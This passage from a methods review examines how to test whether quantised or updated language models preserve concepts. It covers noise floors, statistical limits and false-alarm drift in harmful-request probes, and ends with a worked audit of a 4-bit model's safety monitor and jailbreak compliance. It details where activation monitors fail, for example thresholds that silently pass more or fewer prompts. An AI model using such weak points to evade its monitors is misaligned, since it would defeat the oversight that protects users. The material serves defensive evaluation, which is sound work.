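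One problem is that the procedure replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, which is inaccurate even when no feature is removed. These dictionaries left 36 to 41% of the variance unexplained in the original models. As described, the KL divergence includes the effect of this error, which is the same whichever feature is removed. The error would also explain why the values are so large. Removing one feature of thousands should hardly change a prediction, yet 0.695 is more than the divergence of 0.586 between Pythia-410M and Sarkar and Deka's widest student.

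The other problem is that most of the features were probably inactive at the last token, where the effect was measured. The Gemma 3 dictionary has 9,216 features, of which 64 are active on each token. Across the 64 prompts, an average feature is therefore active at the last token only 0.44 times (64 × 64/9,216). Setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing. A feature active on an earlier token can still influence the last one through attention, but this effect is likely to be weaker.

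For example, suppose the reconstruction error alone gives a KL divergence of 0.690, and removing an active feature adds 0.50 if the feature is well preserved and 0.25 if it isn't. Averaged over 64 prompts, these additions shrink to about 0.0035 and 0.0017. The group averages would then be 0.6935 and 0.6917, a difference of 0.25%. A twofold difference in importance would therefore produce the near-equality in the table, and the study gives no error bars that could rule this out.

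Reconstruction error also affects the comparison between models. Borobia and colleagues suggest that removal had less effect in the pruned Gemma models because pruning spread information over more features, but it could equally be because the pruned models' predictions were less sensitive to this error.

A better version would subtract only the chosen feature's contribution from the real activation. It would test each feature on perhaps 50 texts in which it is active and report the average effect per activation, which would also make the comparison fairer to rare features. It would still need a better measure of survival for grouping the features, since most of the matches between these dictionaries probably came from the shared random seed.

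### Quantised models

None of these experiments used a quantised model. Sadeghi and Becker compared separate model families, Sinii and colleagues used fine-tuned versions, and Borobia and colleagues used pruned ones.

The test should be easier on a quantised copy than on any of these. A researcher could add the same vector to both models at the same layer (rotating it first for a quantiser such as QuaRot), adjust the strength so that the side effects are equal, and compare the changes in output. Comparing two 16-bit formats of the original in the same way would again give the noise floor.

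Frozen probes have worked well on 4-bit models, which is a reason to expect gains close to 1. But those results concern only the probe's input activations. Quantisation also rounds the weights of the later layers, so even if a copy has nearly the same activations as the original at layer 12, its later layers could process them differently.

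## What a passing or failing test establishes

A steering gain of 0.8 or a CKA of 0.97 means little without a noise floor. Several controls can provide one, and they rule out different explanations for the score.

### Controls and noise floors

The simplest control compares the original model with itself, so any difference must come from the software or hardware. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, regenerated 100 replies from the unchanged weights of two chat models and got identical text every time. This check catches errors in the code, but zero difference is too strict a noise floor. Running the same weights on different hardware gives a more realistic one. When Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, moved a Mistral-7B model to another type of graphics processor, the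 activations were identical at only one of 17 layers. Yet the share of benign prompts that a frozen probe flagged changed by at most 0.3% in relative terms.

Repeating a measurement on new samples shows how much it depends on the choice of inputs. In the test of 6-bit rounding on Pythia-70M, Duan drew three random sets of about 100,000 tokens, and 63.0%, 63.5% and 64.4% of features survived. A one-point difference between two quantisers tested on different text could therefore be chance. Low false-alarm rates vary much more. A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 benign prompts depends on about ten of them. Shire and Kim split their benign prompts 1,000 times, each time using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it. For one model update, the estimated growth in false alarms ranged from 10-fold to 33-fold in the middle 95% of these splits.

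Shuffling shows what a score would be by chance. If an analyst labels the examples at random and refits the probe, its AUC should be near 0.5. With 250 safe and 200 unsafe test prompts, chance would put it between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of cases. For similarity scores, the analyst shuffles one model's inputs, as in the earlier tests of CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses such shuffles to give any score a meaningful zero. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also corrects for choosing the best pair of layers by repeating that search in each of 500 shuffles.

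A quantised copy will nearly always score higher than this control because it is derived from the original model. A significant result therefore shows only that the two models are related, which was already known. The analyst still needs to know how far below 1 a harmless change would bring the score.

When the original model and its modified copy each have their own trained dictionary, the control is a second dictionary trained on the original model from a different random seed. Borobia and colleagues' dictionaries matched so poorly across seeds that comparing them with a quantised copy's dictionary would show almost nothing about which features survived.

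The hardest control to build is a harmless change as large as the real one. Kaya subtracted a model's original weights from its 4-bit weights to get the rounding error, then added shuffled copies of this error, or random noise of the same size, to the original weights. The real rounding error lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, by 10.3 percentage points. Six random errors of the same size lowered compliance by 1.1 points on average, and reversing the sign of the real error raised it by 3.7 points. Kaya concludes that the shift depends on the specific rounding error, not only on its size.

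That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that rounding is unusually harmful. The six random errors gave shifts from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The shift from rounding is less than two standard deviations from their average, so another error of the same size might cause a shift almost as large. Because the random shifts vary so much, a single random control would have given a poor estimate of the noise floor.

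Comparing quantisation with a matched error also shows whether it does more damage than other disturbances of the same size. That is separate from whether it preserves a concept, since a concept that quantisation erases is lost even if random noise would erase it too. A better baseline for testing preservation is a change that barely affects predictions, such as 8-bit rounding. In Kaya's main test, 8-bit copies changed the judged outcome on 3 to 10% of prompts, but no model's overall rate moved by more than 1.2 points. Different behaviour on a few prompts is therefore not evidence of a loss.

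### What each result supports

In this table, a pass means that the result stayed within a limit set in advance, after allowing for the noise floor.

| Method | A pass supports | A failure supports | Commonest false pass | Commonest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, Procrustes | The inputs' coarse layout is intact | The coarse layout changed | A low-variance concept is erased | A few inputs moved far |
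| Mean CCA | Most directions match after a linear map | Many directions no longer match | Too few inputs | Noise in unimportant directions |
| Neighbour overlap | Inputs keep their nearest neighbours | Neighbourhoods changed | Too few inputs to test fine distinctions | An irrelevant axis stretched |
| Effective rank, neuron counts | The totals are stable | The totals changed | One group replaces another | Rounding noise spreads over many directions |
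| Frozen probe | The old probe still works | The old probe no longer works | AUC holds but the threshold fails | A known rotation was left in place |
| Refitted probe | A linear probe can read the concept | No linear probe was found at this layer | The probe rebuilds the concept from words | Too few examples |
| Cosine of directions | The direction hardly turned | The direction turned | The signal shrank | Sampling noise |
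| Concept regions | The region hardly moved | The region moved or changed shape | The region also holds non-members | One outlier sets the boundary |
| Distances among concepts | Average positions keep their layout | The layout changed | Two concepts swapped | Noisy averages |
| Frozen-dictionary correlation | A feature fires on the same tokens | Its pattern of firing changed | The feature is uniformly weaker | Its strength fell just below the encoder's threshold |
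| Dictionary matching | Training found similar features | Training found different features | Shared random seed | Different random seeds |
| FVU | The old dictionary fits the activations | The old dictionary fits badly | One concept replaces another | A rotation or change of scale |
| Crosscoder | It found no feature specific to one model | A feature fits one model better | A narrow change is missed | The L1 penalty invents a difference |
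| KL divergence | Predictions are similar on this text | Predictions changed | The concept affects only unlikely tokens | Only the output layer changed |
| PRISM bound | Average loss can't change much | Loss could change | Damage is confined to rare inputs | Drift has no effect on the loss |
| Steering | Later layers respond to the direction | This vector has less effect | A strong push works in any direction | The prompt format changed |
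| Removal | The model still relies on the concept here | It relies less on it here | Reconstruction error hides the difference | A second copy does the work |

Using two tests together is most useful when they wrongly pass in different cases. CKA and Procrustes similarity both give more weight to high-variance directions, so passing both is little more evidence than passing one. A frozen probe can detect the loss of a low-variance concept when both scores miss it.

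### How many concepts could still be lost

Suppose an auditor draws 100 concepts at random from a defined list, and all of them survive. If a share *p* of the list had been lost, the chance of this result would be about (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295.

With 95% confidence, quantisation has destroyed no more than about 3% of the list. On a list of 5,000 concepts, that could still be almost 150 concepts, possibly including the ones that matter most. Lowering the limit to 1% requires testing about 300 concepts without a failure.

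The calculation assumes a perfect test. If the test detects only half of all losses, the limit doubles to about 6%. A test may also wrongly fail some intact concepts, perhaps 5% of them, so the auditor should repeat any failed test on new examples before reporting a loss.

The 3% figure doesn't apply to concepts chosen because labelled data was available, such as Sarkar and Deka's six broad concepts. Even if those six had been drawn at random, they could not have ruled out a loss of up to 39%. The 3% figure also doesn't cover meanings missing from the list that concepts are drawn from. A sparse autoencoder's features provide a defined list for random sampling, but it includes only what the autoencoder learned.

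### Concepts missing from the test text

The choice of inputs sets a similar limit. If the test text never mentions nerve agents, no comparison on that text can show whether the model still recognises them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes this point about CKA, whose score on a finite set of inputs guarantees nothing about activations on other inputs unless the set is rich enough to determine them. If one text in 1,000 mentions nerve agents, an auditor needs about 3,000 random texts for a 95% chance of including at least one, so collecting examples on purpose is much more efficient.

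A prompt set built to test a concept can still represent it too narrowly. Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The same thresholds caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, although the models hadn't changed.

The result also depends on the form of the prompt. Kaya's 4-bit Llama complied less often when it wrote its whole reply. When Kaya began the reply with "Sure, here is" on the same prompts, the shift was −1.3 points, indistinguishable from zero.

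### Scores used as training objectives

A high CKA is less informative if the model was trained to produce it. Training that rewards the score, as in Tu and colleagues' 4-bit distillation, will raise it in whatever way is easiest, which may mean matching a few high-variance directions and leaving weak concepts damaged. Muttenthaler and colleagues treat measuring similarity and increasing it as separate goals, and cite cases in which greater similarity didn't improve behaviour.

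*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) tests this by adjusting artificial data to raise its similarity score with recordings of neural activity. Scores near 1, particularly for CKA, did not guarantee that the artificial data encoded the task information as the recordings did. Optimisation can also produce a false alarm. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), a linear layer joined two halves of the same network, and training penalised high CKA at the join. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially unchanged.

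The evaluator therefore needs a measure and inputs that weren't used in training. The measure should also have different weaknesses from the one used in training. If the model was trained on CKA, Procrustes similarity would be a poor choice because it gives heavy weight to many of the same directions. Probes for concepts chosen after training would be better, along with a test of behaviour.

### Thresholds need a use

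Whether a feature correlation of 0.9 or a CKA of 0.99 is good enough depends on what the activations are used for. Shire and Kim show this most clearly, using a probe that detects harmful prompts. They set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to a released successor of the model.

In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or at least halved. No AUC changed by more than 0.006, and Duan's limits for activation monitors flagged none of the cases. Instruction-tuning Mistral-7B raised the share of benign prompts flagged from 1.0% to 15.1%. An update to a later instruction-tuned version instead lowered the share of harmful prompts caught from 73.8% to 36.5%. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, false alarms roughly tripled even though CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer tested.

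Small shifts in scores can raise the share of benign inputs flagged without changing AUC, because a threshold set to flag 1% of benign inputs lies in the tail of their scores. If those scores follow a bell curve and an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the share of benign inputs flagged rises from 1% to about 9%, while AUC stays the same.

The best check is to rescore the benign prompts that set the threshold after the model is updated, and count how many are now flagged. In Shire and Kim's tests, this count identified 94% of the layers with damaged false-alarm rates and cleared 89% of the others. A rule based on AUC identified 2% of the damaged layers. Resetting the threshold on the stored benign prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. However, resetting the threshold can't restore lost detection, and benign prompts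 alone won't reveal that loss.

None of these updates was a quantisation, so the figures don't predict how a 4-bit copy will behave. Shire and Kim also chose their definition of damage, a doubling or halving, after seeing the first results. The owner of a monitor should base the limit on how many false alarms staff can handle and how many missed harmful requests are acceptable.

*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) links a drift limit to whether a search system returns the same top result. The method runs both models on unlabelled inputs and records how much quantisation changed the score differences between the top result and the others. With 999 inputs and a 5% error limit, the cut-off is the 950th smallest change. The system accepts the quantised model's top result only if its lead over the runner-up is at least that large. If later inputs come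 from the same distribution, at most 5% will have an accepted top result that differs from the original model's.

The same idea would work for a probe. Suppose quantisation moves the probe's score by no more than 0.4 on 95% of calibration prompts. Scores more than 0.4 from the threshold should then give the original decision, with the same 5% limit on errors. Prompts that score within 0.4 of the threshold can go to a slower check.

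Borrowed thresholds provide much weaker evidence. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) derives its pass and critical thresholds from 14 models and then classifies the same 14, so its perfect accuracy doesn't show that the thresholds work on other models, as the paper acknowledges. Varying a threshold at least shows whether a conclusion depends on it. Duan's contrast between quantised and fine-tuned monitors held when the maximum allowed fall in AUC was varied from 0.03 to 0.07. Across that range, fewer than 7% of quantised cases failed, compared with over 35% for every type of LoRA update.

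A small sample can hide a large loss, so the lack of a statistically significant difference is not enough for a pass. Kaya counts two models as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero. If the interval crosses that limit, the result is undecided.

### A worked audit of a 4-bit model

Suppose a company runs a harmful-request probe on a 16-bit chat model and wants to switch to a 4-bit copy. The probe flags 1% of benign prompts and catches 70% of harmful ones. The company can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 2% and a 5-percentage-point drop in detection. An auditor writes down these limits, the exact build, the layer and the prompt format before testing.

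The auditor collects 10,000 benign prompts from real traffic, including some that only sound dangerous. Half are for the test and half are for resetting the threshold if necessary. The auditor also collects 1,000 harmful prompts, 100 in each of ten categories. None of these prompts appeared in the probe's training data. With 5,000 test prompts, a false-alarm rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. If the two models' decisions differ on 6% of harmful prompts, the change in detection rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points overall but nearly 5 within one category, so this audit can miss a moderate loss in a single category.

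The tests run in this order:

1. Run the original model twice on the new prompts, then run an 8-bit copy.
2. Apply the frozen probe and its old threshold to the 4-bit copy, after undoing any known rotation.
3. If that fails, reset the threshold on the reserved benign prompts and test again.
4. If that fails, refit the probe on its original training prompts, set a new threshold on the reserved benign prompts and test again. Compare it with a probe fitted to the input embeddings.
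5. Whatever the probes show, compare how often the original and the 4-bit copy refuse harmful and benign requests.

CKA isn't on the list because no value of it would change the decision.

| Result | Decision | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The original fails on the new prompts | Repair the monitor first | The fault was there before quantisation |
| The old probe and threshold pass | Keep both | The monitor works on this copy for prompts like these |
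| The old probe passes only with a new threshold | Replace the threshold | The scores moved, but the probe still separates the classes |
| Only the refitted probe passes | Replace the probe | A linear probe can still read the distinction |
| The refitted probe fails | Don't use this monitor on the copy | No adequate linear probe was found here, though the concept may survive |
| An interval crosses a limit | Collect more prompts | The test is undecided |
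| The refusal test fails | Don't release the copy | Its behaviour changed, whatever the probes can read |

Suppose the probe, at its old threshold, flags 2.6% of benign prompts on the 4-bit copy and catches 78% of harmful ones. The false-alarm rate is too high, so the auditor resets the threshold. The probe then flags 1.1% and catches 69%. Both results are within the limits even after allowing for sampling error, so the company can keep the probe with its new threshold.

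Published results give some reason to expect an outcome at least this good. Duan found little loss of AUC after quantisation, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that quantisation alone affected XSTest probes much less than fine-tuning for refusals did. But these results mainly test ranking, and the audit also has to check the threshold.

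The refusal test may give a different result. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that four standard probes of internal activations failed to distinguish quantised models with dangerous changes in refusal from the rest. In *Silent Alarm* (2026), a 4-bit Qwen model separated dangerous prompts from safe ones about as well as before, but its measured tendency to comply got worse. Perplexity is not a substitute for testing refusal either. Kaya found that applying half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B barely changed the probability it gave to reference text but lowered its rate of compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points.

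Suppose the company tests 400 jailbreak prompts and its 4-bit copy's compliance rate is 2 percentage points higher than the original model's, with an interval from −2 to +6. If the limit is 5 points, the result is undecided because the interval extends past the limit. Testing about 1,600 prompts would halve the interval's width, and the copy would pass if the estimate stayed at 2 points.

The auditor could then report that this build refuses about as often as the original on prompts like those tested, and that the probe works on it with the new threshold. The company would need a new audit if it switched to a different quantiser, even at the same number of bits. Kaya's default 4-bit builds changed how two models responded to harmful requests, while 4-bit builds of the same models in another common format, Q4_K_M, showed no detectable shift.
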